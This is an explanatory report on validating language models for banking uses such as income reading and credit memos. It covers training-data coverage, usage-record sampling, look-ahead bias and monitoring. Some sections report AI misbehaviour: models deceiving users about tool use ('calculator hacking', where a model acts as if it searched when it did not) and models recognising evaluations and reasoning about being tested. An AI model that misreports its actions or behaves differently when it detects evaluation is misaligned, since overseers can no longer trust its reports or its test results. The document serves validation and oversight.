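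Proportions matter less for a large language model than for a scorecard, because the language model has more room to learn each kind of case separately. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) tested this with models of 3 billion parameters (adjustable internal values). The number of languages in the training data rose from 25 to 400 while the amount of English stayed fixed, and the models' English did not get worse. But the total also stayed fixed, at 100 billion tokens, so the original non-English languages lost some of their share. A bank that depends on one of those languages therefore can't rely on this result.

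Checking coverage is difficult because nobody knows m_k and the validator can define the kinds as broadly or narrowly as they like. If the kinds are narrow enough, every model has gaps. For example, Spanish text is plentiful on the web, but Spanish bank statements are private and probably rare there, and statements from one credit union in Puerto Rico may be missing altogether.

### Inspecting an open corpus

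A few developers publish all their training data. The Allen Institute for AI does so for its OLMo models. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) puts the training data for one of them, OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, at 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, counting both the original text and the examples from later training.

The simplest method is to search the text and count. A program called infini-gram lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. This puts all the occurrences of "recibo de nómina" (payslip) next to one another. The program finds the first and last and counts the occurrences by subtracting their places in the list, without rereading the whole corpus.

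Counting strings is only a rough guide to what the model could have learned. One company may appear under several names, so *LMEnt* (2025) counts linked mentions of people, places and organisations as well as matching text. Only about 13,000 of the 7.3 million entities in its corpus had more than 1,000 hyperlinks. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) tries to count facts by looking for sentences that mention both of the things a fact connects. Neither method would distinguish a payslip from an article about how to read one, so the validator also has to read some of the documents.

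To measure something broader than a phrase, such as consumer lending in Mexico, the validator can sort documents by topic. If one document in 100,000 is on the topic, the OLMo corpus contains about 32,000 of them, but a random sample of 10,000 documents has only a 10% chance of including one. An automatic classifier can check every document, but if it wrongly flags 0.1% of the other documents, it produces 3.2 million false positives, and only about 1% of the documents it flags are on the topic. The validator can estimate that percentage by reading a few hundred of the flagged documents, then use it to correct the count.

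OLMoTrace works backwards from an answer. The steps are:

1. Find every stretch of the answer that appears word for word in the training data and can't be extended without losing the match.
2. Keep the stretches made of the least common words, which are usually also long.
3. Retrieve up to ten training documents for each.
4. Merge overlapping stretches, and combine extracts that come from the same document.
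5. Rank the documents by how relevant they are to the question and answer.

Tracing an average answer to its training data takes about 4.5 seconds. Suppose an OLMo model drafts a credit memo and writes that lenders usually want a firm's cash flow to be at least 1.25 times its loan payments. Tracing might show whether that phrase occurs in a regulator's handbook or a blog post.

Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn against treating the documents OLMoTrace retrieves as the cause of the answer or as support for it. The method also misses paraphrases. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming the variables in a piece of code often stopped OLMoTrace from ranking the true source first, because each new name broke the match. It would presumably also fail on a memo that restates its source in different words.

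### What a bank can find out about a closed corpus

Most banks use models whose training data they can't search. *Mining Large Language Models for Low-Resource Language Data* (2026) compared models from OpenAI and Google on two West African languages, Hausa and Fongbe. It suggested that differences in training data may explain the gaps in performance, but could not test this because neither company discloses how much data in each language it used.

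The nearest thing to official support for a coverage review comes from the EU. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required providers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Providers of older models have until August 2027. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) is mainly about copyright and other legal rights, but the Commission also hopes that companies building on a model will use the summary to assess the diversity of its data.

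The template covers several items on the bank's list. Providers give the latest date on which they collected data and describe the languages. They describe regional or demographic features only where this is relevant and readily available. They name large public datasets and list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, by amount of content, though smaller companies can list fewer.

But the European Commission doesn't ask for the exact mix of sources. For text, providers choose one of three size ranges, and the middle one runs from a billion to ten trillion tokens, a factor of 10,000. The figure isn't broken down by language either, so the validator can learn that Spanish is present but can't calculate N p_k.

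OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is a good example of what a bank receives. The table compares it with what a validator could do for OLMo.

| What the bank wants to know | Open OLMo data | OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of Spanish | Classify the documents and count | "Substantial representation" of EU official languages, with no amounts |
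| Spanish bank statements | Search, then read the matches | Not mentioned |
| Lending rules | Search for each rule by name | "Legal and government resources" among the crawled sites, none of them named |
| Period | Search for dated events | Web pages crawled from about March 2013 to May 2026, other data up to August 2026 |

OpenAI ticked "more than 10 trillion tokens" for text and named one large public dataset, Common Crawl. It also disclosed that it uses other models to create training examples in languages and subjects where data are scarce, so a count of Spanish or Hausa web pages could understate how much text in those languages the model learned from.

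Other providers disclose no more about websites. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that none of the summaries named the specific sites a provider had crawled, and that most providers who used Common Crawl did not give the version. The lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since grown to 80 summaries, and 46 models still lack one. The lab grades GPT-6 Astra's summary C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, and gives its best grades to small, open projects.

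A provider can give more helpful information in the same template. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes how the makers of Bielik, a Polish model, used an optional field to explain that their data came from Polish and EU legal and administrative sources and included Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian. A Polish bank could learn something about coverage from that. But Bielik's makers built it on another company's model, and their description covers only the data they added.

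Even a full list of sources would not show how the provider chose and filtered them. Orr (2026) makes this criticism of both the EU rule and a similar Californian law in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, and cites research showing that web crawlers can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites. A provider could list a Mexican regulator's website but discard most of its pages in a quality filter.

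### Does frequency in training predict errors?

All this effort is worthwhile only if models do worse on what they have seen less of. The best-known evidence comes from models of images. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, examined 34 models that either match pictures with text or generate pictures from it. They counted how often 4,029 concepts, such as types of bird or aircraft, appeared in five training datasets, and for their main results they required both the picture and its caption to show the concept. Performance followed a log-linear relation,

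$$\text{performance} \approx a + b\,\log_{10} n$$

where n is the number of training examples of the concept. Each tenfold increase in examples adds the same amount, b. If a model recognises 40% of pictures of something it saw 1,000 times and 50% of something it saw 10,000 times, it needs 100,000 examples to reach 60%.

Models might do better on common concepts only because the training data included near-copies of the test pictures. To check this, Udandarao and colleagues took a set of 200 million examples, removed the 50 million most similar to the test pictures, and trained a new model on the rest. The relation between how common a concept was and how well the model did on it still held.

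If language models follow the same curve, there is no natural value for m_k, because more text always helps a little. A validator should then compare amounts of text in powers of ten, since going from 100 to 1,000 documents about a product would matter as much as going from a million to ten million.

Open language models behave in a broadly similar way when recalling facts. *NanoKnow* (2026) counted how many documents in a small model's training data contained the answer to each question. The model was more than twice as accurate when the answer appeared in more than 50 documents as when it appeared in one to five. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that accuracy rises with both the frequency of the thing being asked about and the frequency of the particular name used for it. A model might therefore answer questions about a borrower correctly when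 they use its brand name but not when they use its registered name.

*Beyond the Reported Cutoff* (Shah, Ye and colleagues, 2025) is the most relevant study for a bank. It tested language models on the annual revenue of 17,621 companies listed in the United States. The 197,011 questions covered the years 1980 to 2022, and an answer within 10% of the true figure counted as correct. Llama-3-70B was right for 54% of companies when asked about 2017 but only 6% when asked about 1995. When a company's market value was ten times larger, the odds of a correct answer were about 2.7 times as high, enough to raise a 20% success rate to 41%.

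The models also gave more wrong figures for larger companies. For the same model, a tenfold increase in market value raised by about a fifth the odds of an answer more than 10% off. This is possible because a model could also give no figure, and did so more often for small companies. A missing figure is much safer for a loan officer than a plausible wrong one, so in this respect the model is more dangerous to use for better-covered companies.

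Shah and colleagues used company size as a stand-in for how much people write about a company and did not count any training text. The models they tested are also now old. Calderon's group at Google Research and the Technion tested newer models and explained the errors differently.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested whether models had stored 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and whether they could recall them. They tested storage by giving a model the passage leading up to a fact and having it finish the sentence or answer a question. They tested recall by asking about the fact without the passage, in different wordings and in both directions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but couldn't recall 25% to 33% of them without first reasoning at length. Rare facts were only a few percentage points less likely to be stored than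 popular ones, but the gap in recall often exceeded 25 points.

These models still make more errors on rare facts, but usually not because the facts were missing from the training data. A reviewer who checked coverage and found such a fact in the corpus would have wrongly concluded that the model could use it. Because nearly every developer trains on Wikipedia, the study can't show what happens with facts that were never in the training data, such as the accounts of a private bakery.

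For languages, the relation remains strong. Burkert and colleagues, who work for the language-services company RWS, had more than 50 models translate English texts into 29 languages and back, and compared the results with the originals. Translation quality had a correlation of 0.86 with the logarithm of a language's share of Common Crawl, which means the logarithm accounts for about three-quarters of the variation in quality between languages. The number of speakers is a poor substitute for this share. Nepali has about three times as many speakers as Czech but less than a twentieth of Czech's share.

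That correlation doesn't isolate the effect of web text, because the languages with the most text also get the most attention from developers in later training. Scores also differ widely between models. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash averaged 93.0 on high-resource languages (those with plenty of text) and 79.4 on low-resource ones. The next-best model scored 64.4 on the low-resource languages, although both developers had the same web to draw on.

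Some measured gaps have nothing to do with coverage. French has almost the same share of Common Crawl as Spanish, yet *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) initially measured a loss of 17.6% for GPT-5 when a test was moved from English to French. The loss for French was sometimes larger than for Swahili or Telugu. The paper attributes such results partly to errors in translating the test. A validator who tests the income reader on machine-translated payslips could likewise blame the training data for translation errors.

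### Making up for thin coverage

Critics of the coverage view argue that a gap in the web text used to train a model needn't matter, because web text is only the first stage of its training. Later training can add new skills from few examples, a bank can supply the relevant documents with each request, and a model can use reasoning to reach an answer it can't produce immediately.

*The Coverage Principle* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect limits to the first of these. It uses "coverage" for something different, the probability that the model, before later training, already gives to good answers. If that probability is c, the chance that at least one of N attempts is good is

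$$1-(1-c)^N$$

If c is 10%, twenty attempts have an 88% chance of producing at least one good answer that later training can reward. If c is 0.01%, the chance is only 0.2%, so later training has almost nothing to reinforce. A validator can use this idea without seeing any training data, by asking a model the same question twenty times and counting the good answers.

Later training can widen the gap between languages. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) tested six families of models on grammar and found accuracy 30 to 35 percentage points lower in the languages with the least text than in those with the most. The versions given later training did worse than the originals in every group of languages, and the loss was greatest where text was scarce. But a model that judges grammar poorly may still read a payslip correctly.

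If documents are supplied with a request, which is known as retrieval, the model doesn't need to have memorised a borrower's figures. The income reader works this way, since the payslip contains the answer. But the model still has to interpret the text. In *NanoKnow*, accuracy rose with the frequency of the answer in training even when the model had the source text in front of it. *Language-Routed RAG and Direct Option Scoring for Multilingual Financial QA* (2026) used retrieval for financial exam questions. On the Hindi questions, its best system built from openly available models scored 17 percentage points below Claude Opus 4.7. The paper attributes this more to the underlying model's ability than to the quality of the retrieved documents. Opus may have had both more Hindi text and better later training, so the comparison doesn't show which of them a weaker model lacks.

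The case for reasoning is stronger. Calderon and colleagues found that letting a model reason before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts it had stored but could not directly recall. Burkert's group also found that reasoning reliably improved translation. But on the medical questions in *HealMed* (2026), a version of Qwen3 that reasons before answering was still 21.7 percentage points less accurate in Thai, Swahili and Zulu than in six languages with more text.

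A model can also learn a misleading shortcut from plentiful text. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counted mentions of 215 countries and territories in an OLMo model's training data. Larger countries tended to appear more often, with a correlation of 0.62 between the logarithms of area and frequency. A model could therefore do fairly well at comparing countries' sizes by guessing that the one mentioned more often is larger. If a credit model learned the same shortcut for companies, it would overrate well-known borrowers, and adding more text about them would make the error worse.

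### What a gap tells the validator

A bank can identify some gaps in training data without testing the model. OpenAI gives 6 August 2026 as the latest collection date for GPT-6 Astra's training data, and the OCC published its framework for examiners on 4 November. If a compliance officer asks the model about the framework without attaching it or letting the model search for it, any details in the answer are guesses. The EU summary is most useful to a bank for its dates, and it takes ten minutes to read.

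Most gaps only make errors more likely. Suppose the bank starts to receive income documents in Tagalog. Burkert and colleagues put Tagalog in their lowest tier despite its roughly 80 million speakers, because much of the Philippine web is in English. If the validator tests 30 of the documents and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be almost 10%. With no errors in 150, it could be about 2%. The validator might reasonably stop at 30 for a new layout of English payslip, since the model already reads hundreds of similar documents well. The validator has no such reason to be optimistic about Tagalog, so they should ask for 150 test documents or have staff read the Tagalog documents meanwhile.

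If the model then reads the 150 correctly, the bank can use it for ordinary Tagalog documents, even if the vendor collected very little Tagalog. The model may have learned the layout from English payslips and needed very few Tagalog words.

Finding no gap in the training data is much weaker evidence than finding one. Even if an open corpus contains the right kind of text, the text may be wrong, or the model may fail to recall it when a loan officer asks. If the corpus is closed, the finding may rest only on the vendor's description of the data as "multilingual". A validator who finds ample Spanish in the training data should still test the model on the Spanish bank statements, which it misread 16% of the time.

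## Whether tests on cases from real use predict live performance

A validator who wants more Spanish bank statements can take them from applications the bank has already received. The same approach might work for an assistant that accepts any request. If the bank saves everything its employees type, within a few months it has a record of what they ask for, how they word it, and how often they make each kind of request. The bank could treat this record as the target population that a general-purpose model seemed to lack, and test each new model on a random sample of it.

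### What the large usage records contain

Vendors have the largest records of real use. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers messages sent to ChatGPT between July 2024 and September 2026. It excludes users who gave an age under 18 or opted out of having their data used for training. It also excludes company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so OpenAI expects it to under-represent business and technical uses.

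These exclusions can change the conclusions. In a sample of 100,000 conversations, the share of work-related messages fell steadily from July 2024 to December 2025. But Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) adds that people who used ChatGPT for work often got their companies to buy more expensive plans. The data excludes messages on company plans, so part of the fall may be due to people moving their work to those plans.

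Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a similar series called the Economic Index. For the January edition, *Economic primitives*, Anthropic (2026) drew a million conversations at random from one week in November 2025 and removed those flagged as possible safety violations. The sample included more than 3,000 kinds of work task. The ten most common accounted for 24% of conversations, so the others averaged about 0.025% each. A task with that share has a 78% chance of not appearing in a random sample of 1,000 conversations. A validator could therefore have a perfectly representative sample and still not test most of the tasks people use the model for.

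The mix of uses also changes quickly. In *Learning curves*, the March edition, Anthropic (2026) found that coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations in three months, partly because students in some countries were on holiday during the second sample. In the June edition, which replaced one-week samples with continuous sampling, Anthropic (2026) found that personal use rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the American filing deadline, as on an average day in May. A bank's assistant probably has similar peaks at the end of each quarter, so the bank should sample from a whole year if it can.

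None of these populations is the imaginary bank's own, and outsiders can't easily find a better one. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) points out that a handful of companies hold most of the data and that the public collections lean towards casual use. The bank has to keep its own records or persuade the vendor to describe the requests that similar customers make.

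### Replaying old conversations through a new model

The most thorough test of the proposal comes from OpenAI. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used conversations with one model to forecast how often the next would misbehave. The steps are:

1. Sample conversations with the current model at random and cut each one off after a message from the user.
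2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Look through the replies for kinds of misbehaviour nobody has seen before.
4. Count how often each known kind occurs, and use that rate as the forecast.
5. After release, count the same things in live conversations and compare.

Write D_Y for the conversations people had with the old model Y, D_X for those they will have with the new model X, and c for a rule that returns 1 if a reply misbehaves and 0 if it doesn't. The forecast and the quantity it estimates are

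$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim D_Y}\left[c(X(h))\right] \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}_{h\sim D_X}\left[c(X(h))\right]$$

where h is a conversation up to the user's message and X(h) is the new model's reply. The two differ only in the population, so the method works if people ask the new model roughly what they asked the old one.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or deceiving the user about a tool. When the live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts gave the correct direction 84% of the time. For the kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI also tests with deliberately difficult prompts, the forecasts were correct 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts. A representative sample of ordinary requests therefore predicted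 the direction of change much better than a collection of hard ones, which supports the proposal.

The forecasts were less accurate about the size of the rates. Most were within a factor of two to five of the live rate. The worst was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the live rate was 35.2, which is 21 times as high.

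For GPT-5.4, the replay was no better on average than a forecast that nothing would change, though it beat that forecast on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. It did better on the kinds whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, beating the forecast on 8 of 11. A bank about to switch models mostly wants to know what will change, so the replay would still be useful.

The researchers also found that differences between the test setup and the live system caused more error than differences in the population. They replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. The model and the population were then the same as in live use, so any remaining difference had to come from the test setup, such as tools that behaved differently. They compared this with a replay of the previous model's conversations to isolate the effect of the population. With a perfect setup, the largest remaining error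 would have been a factor of about 2.5.

A bank's validator may have an ideal sample of documents for testing the income reader but feed them to the model as clean files, while the live system first shrinks every photograph to save storage. The test should use the same upload page, compression and instructions as a real application.

Williams and colleagues excluded company accounts, requests sent by other firms' software and conversations with attached files. All three exclusions would apply to both the income reader and the credit-memo assistant, so the accuracy figures don't transfer to them. A public collection isn't a good substitute for the bank's own records either. When the researchers used WildChat, the collection of volunteers' conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the replay results correctly predicted which of two models would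 misbehave less only 64% of the time.

### People may stop asking for what the model does badly

Usage records can also underrepresent the tasks a model does badly if staff stop sending it that work. A lender's repayment records have a similar gap because they cover only the applicants it accepted.

Suppose t(x) is the share of the bank's work that is of kind x, and b(x) is the chance that an employee brings such a task to the model. The share of kind x in the record is

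$$q_{\text{record}}(x)=\frac{t(x)\,b(x)}{\sum_{x'} t(x')\,b(x')}$$

Here b(x) has the same role as the chance of acceptance in lending. Say a bank has 1,000 suitable tasks a day, of which 800 are easy and 200 are hard. The model fails on 2% of the easy tasks and 30% of the hard ones. Employees bring it 80% of the easy tasks but only 10% of the hard ones, so the record contains 640 easy tasks and 20 hard ones, with a failure rate of 2.8%. If a manager sees that rate and requires employees to use the model for all 1,000 tasks, the failure rate rises to 7.6%.

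The gap does no harm if employees will go on choosing which tasks to bring to the model, because those tasks are then the target population. It matters when the bank makes the model compulsory, gives it to a new department or removes the employee who was choosing the tasks.

This gap is much easier to close than the one in lending, because the bank has a file copy of every credit memo, including those that officers wrote without help. The validator can draw memos at random from the files, give the underlying accounts to the model and check the results. This is equivalent to lending to randomly chosen applicants, but it takes only a few days' reading. This method doesn't work for tasks that leave no file, such as a quick question to a colleague.

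So far, the evidence for this argument is indirect. Anthropic notes in the January edition that if users avoid tasks they expect the model to fail, recorded success rates will overstate what it can do. The company then compares how success falls as tasks get longer. Among requests sent by other companies' software, the success rate drops to 50% for tasks that would take a person about 3.5 hours. For conversations on the Claude website, the trend line doesn't reach 50% until about 19 hours. On a benchmark from the research group METR, which assigns a fixed set of software tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate fell to 50% at 2 hours.

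Selection would produce this pattern, but there are other explanations. In a conversation, a person can break a long task into steps and correct mistakes along the way. The tasks on METR's benchmark also differ from those in the conversations, the 19-hour figure is an extrapolation, and Claude itself judged whether each conversation had succeeded.

The March edition also reports that people who had signed up at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. The difference was still 3 to 4 points after Anthropic controlled for the task and other factors. The earlier users may have learned to use the model better, but Anthropic acknowledges possible survivorship bias, since people who signed up a year ago and then gave up aren't in the data. If half of new users succeed 60% of the time and half 80%, and the first half leave, the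 average rises from 70% to 80% although nobody has improved.

A controlled experiment shows that a model's behaviour can change what people ask. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) analysed 11,273 conversations from a three-week trial that randomly assigned 1,015 Americans a flattering chatbot, one that contradicted them or a balanced one. Oracle use, which the paper defines as turning to a model with subjective personal questions, made up 5.4% of use with the flattering chatbot, 5.5% with the contradicting one and 4.4% with the balanced one. The effect was modest, didn't grow over the three weeks and doesn't involve a chatbot failing at anything.

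EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that data analysis made up 33.7% of researchers' Claude sessions but an estimated 27.6% of their working time. This suggests that session records over-represent data analysis relative to researchers' work, perhaps because the model is good at it, though sessions and hours are different units.

None of this shows that people drop a task because a model failed at it. OpenAI's replay counts slightly against a strong effect, because swapping GPT-5.2's conversations for GPT-5.4's changed the forecasts fairly little. But the two models were closely related, so people had little reason to change their habits. A bank could settle the question for its own staff by checking whether employees whose request failed are less likely to make the same kind of request a few days later than employees whose request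 succeeded.

### Tests on a period the model has already read about

Even a sample with the right mix can give a result that doesn't hold in live use. Scorecard builders guard against chance patterns with an out-of-time test, which uses loans made after those in the development sample. Suppose a bank tests a language model by having it read companies' 2022 accounts and predict which companies defaulted by 2024. This would be a fair test of a scorecard built on loans from 2020, but a language model whose training data run to 2026 may have read about the defaults, so it could do better on the test than in live use.

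Suppose a test covers 1,000 companies, and the model has memorised what happened to 300 of them. It gets 95% of those right and correctly forecasts 60% of the other 700, so it scores 70.5% on the test. When the bank uses the model on companies whose outcomes aren't yet known, its accuracy is 60%.

Economists call this look-ahead bias. The worry is realistic because the models that Shah and colleagues tested could state many listed companies' past revenues from memory. Telling a model to ignore everything after 2022 may not be enough. *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) describes a Federal Reserve study that found language models recalled the approximate dates of economic data releases but were sometimes off by several days. A model that gets dates wrong can't reliably keep later information out of its answer.

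*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) proposes a statistical test. The researcher first asks the model, without giving it any news, whether a company's shares went up or down in some period. The probability it puts on "up" or "down", as opposed to not knowing, measures how much it seems to remember. Call this L. The researcher then gives it the headlines from before the period, collects its forecast f, and compares the forecasts with the actual returns Y. The test amounts to fitting

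$$Y = a + b f + c L + d\,(f\times L) + \text{error}$$

and checking whether d is positive, which would mean that the forecasts track the outcomes more closely where the model remembers more. In the paper's own model, that can happen only if memory is leaking into the forecasts. In practice, large companies are both easier to remember and the subject of more informative headlines, so a validator should compare companies of similar size before blaming memory.

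*AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (2026) uses four other checks on currency forecasts. One compares two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, whose training data end on different dates. If GPT-4o beats GPT-3.5 only in the months covered by its own training data but not by GPT-3.5's, memory is the likely reason. Another builds an investment portfolio from what the model recalls when asked about past currency returns. A forecast counts as reasoning only if it beats that portfolio.

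The cleanest remedy is to test only on outcomes later than the training data, but this is very slow for credit. OpenAI collected data for GPT-6 Astra until August 2026. Loans made after that will not have 18-month outcomes until at least February 2028, when the bank will probably be using another model. Removing companies' names from the accounts helps somewhat, but a model may still identify a well-known company from its figures. Its training data will also cover any recession that followed the loan, even if it does not mention the borrower.

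The income reader is much safer, because applicants' payslips aren't on the web and the right answer is on the page. The danger is that the bank sends its 1,000 test documents and the correct answers to a vendor whose terms allow training on customers' data. The next version of the model may then do well on those documents and no better on others.

### Wording, layout and repeated tries

Testers usually ask a model each question once. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) measured how much answers vary when a question is repeated or presented differently. They wrote 136 simple questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and three variants of each that changed the names, the order of clauses or the layout. Eighteen models answered each of the 544 versions six times.

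On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. Kelly and colleagues then estimated how often a model would be right on all 16 tries at a question, with four tries at each of its four versions. For the same five models, these estimates averaged 86% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%.

Part of this fall is to be expected, because a single mistake in 16 answers counts as a failure. Most of the fall came from adding the variants. When the five models had to answer the same version correctly four times, they succeeded 95.5% of the time on average, barely worse than on a single try. If success on one version were independent of success on the others, the rate for all four would be 0.955⁴, or 83%, which is close to the 86% they achieved. A model that gets one version right every time may therefore get a near-identical one wrong every time. In one set of questions about spatial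 relations, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, which accounted for 78 of the set's 89 wrong answers.

The collection includes only questions that at least one of a panel of models got wrong. This makes it deliberately harder for models than everyday questions, so the 86% isn't an estimate of how any model would do at a bank. People answered only 91% of the original questions correctly on one try, and they weren't asked to repeat the test 16 times.

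A validator can still learn how to spread a fixed testing budget. Reading 1,000 different documents once is better than reading 250 documents four times, because rereading a document adds little. For the assistant, the test has to include many employees' ways of asking for the same thing. Usage records are useful here because they contain the typing errors and half-finished sentences that an employee writing test questions would leave out.

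Inconsistency also makes fraud easier. Suppose the model has a 2% chance of reading a certain payslip too high, independently each time. An applicant who can upload it again after every refusal has an 18% chance of succeeding within ten tries. The 2% from the test was correct for a single reading, but the live system let applicants retry until an error favored them.

### Models that recognise a test

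A model that can distinguish tests from live use might behave better in tests. To measure how easily GPT-5.2 could do this, Williams and colleagues gave it complete records of its own sessions and asked whether each came from real use or a test. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with 98.9% to 100% of the sessions from each kind of conventional test. It relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called "solution.py".

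A model can recognise a test without thinking about it during the test. A separate monitor found reasoning about how the model was being checked in 0.12% of real conversations, compared with 62% and 76% of sessions in two groups of conventional alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception. This reasoning was also more likely to have affected what the model did in those tests than in real conversations. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model, reports more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated.

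Replayed conversations largely avoided the problem. Their rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use on all three of the researchers' measures. This is another reason to test on real cases, besides the fact that they come in the right proportions.

An income reader seems unlikely to behave differently on a test payslip, and a sample of real documents sent through the live system would contain no signs of a test. Agents are a greater concern, because an agent in a practice copy of the bank's systems, where every customer is called Test and every balance is $10,000, has good reason to conclude that its actions have no real consequences. The validator should fill the copy with realistic customers, and should be cautious about a clean result if the agent's written reasoning mentions being tested.

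### Vendors change the model after the test

A scorecard stays the same until the bank changes it, but a vendor can replace a model that the bank uses over the internet, even the day after the bank approves it. While Kelly and colleagues were preparing their questions, Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and sent requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash, so they had to leave the older model out of their results.

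A new version is usually better on average, but it can make mistakes that the old one didn't, and the average won't show them. Suppose the old version misread 43 of 1,000 documents and the new one misreads 30. If the old version read 18 of those 30 correctly, staff who have learned where to expect errors will look in the wrong places for those 18. The validator should compare the versions document by document as well as in total.

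Changing a model's settings can matter as much as changing its version. Vendors let customers choose how long a model reasons before it answers, and longer reasoning costs more. Kelly and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 was right on all 16 tries 68% of the time at the highest setting and 35% of the time at a low one. A bank that validates a model at the high setting and then lowers the setting to save money can no longer rely on that validation, even though the model's name hasn't changed.

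A model's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same. Williams and colleagues tracked weekly rates of misbehaviour and found that, for the typical category, the rate varied more within one model's period of use than it changed from one model to the next. They couldn't separate the causes, which include changes in what people asked and OpenAI's updates to the standing instructions it gives the model. A bank can ask the vendor to keep the version fixed for an agreed period and to announce changes in advance. It should also record the version, settings and instructions with every answer, so that it can later tell which model made a mistake.

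### How many clean cases rule out a rare failure

Suppose the validator checks n independent cases and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest rate that is still compatible with a clean test, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

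If 3,000 cases produce no failures, the validator can conclude only that the failure rate is below 0.1%. For a bank that processes 20,000 documents a year, that could still mean up to 20 failures a year. Reading all 3,000 cases once takes 250 hours at five minutes each. A single failure in the test raises the upper limit to about 0.16%, and the validator would then need about 4,700 cases in total, with no second failure, to bring it back to 0.1%.

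Even a vendor's large store of records can miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. A replay of a million conversations has about a 10% chance of including one. If it includes none, the result supports only an upper limit of three in a million, which is thirty times the true rate. They suggest oversampling conversations that are more likely to go wrong and correcting for this afterwards, as with any stratified sample. This helps if testers know which conversations those are, but not if the failure arises from something only the new model can do, because nobody will have asked the old model to do it.

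The formula assumes independent cases, which are hard to get for agents. An agent may take 200 actions on one loan application, so 3,000 clean actions might come from only 15 applications. The actions within one application aren't independent, since each depends on what the earlier ones found. The validator therefore has to count whole applications, and 15 clean ones support only the claim that fewer than 18% of applications would contain a failure.

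One application can also affect the next if the agent changes a customer record that both use. All the tests may also run on the same practice copy of the bank's systems. If that copy never has a slow connection or a missing file, running more tests won't show how the agent reacts to either.

Testing on the live systems would solve this, but the agent could then do the damage the test is supposed to prevent. OpenAI's researchers instead had a language model imitate the responses of the agent's tools, using about 120,000 coding sessions from OpenAI's own staff. Another model then saw a real session and an imitation side by side and had to pick the real one. With no additional help, the imitation fooled it 11.6% of the time. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the imitating model could also see the original session, the code as it was at the time, a database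 of past responses and a read-only copy of network services.

That result is impressive for programming, where a company can restore its code to the state it was in on any past day. But a bank can't restore an applicant's employer to an earlier state. If the model imitating employers always has them reply promptly and politely, a thousand simulated applications will all share the same unrealistic assumption.

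### Watching prompts and answers after launch

Tests before launch can't settle how well the model will perform in live use, so the bank has to keep checking afterward. One method is to monitor the prompts. A program called an embedding model turns each prompt into a list of several hundred numbers, with similar lists for prompts that have similar meanings. The bank can sort the lists from the validation period into, for example, 20 groups and use the PSI to track each group's share from month to month. It can also train a classifier to distinguish this month's prompts from the original ones. Prompts far from every group deserve human review first, because the test contained nothing like them.

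The answers can be watched in the same way. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) proposes asking the model the same things repeatedly, keeping the distribution of its answers, and measuring how far this has moved:

$$D_{t,j} = D(\hat p_{t,j},\,\hat p_{t-1,j}) \quad\text{or}\quad D_{t,j} = D(\hat p_{t,j},\,\hat p_{0,j})$$

Here j is a condition, such as a standard prompt or the same prompt with one detail changed, p̂ is the distribution of answers under that condition at time t, and D is a measure of distance between distributions. The left-hand version compares the answers with those from the previous period, and the right-hand version compares them with those from the original validation.

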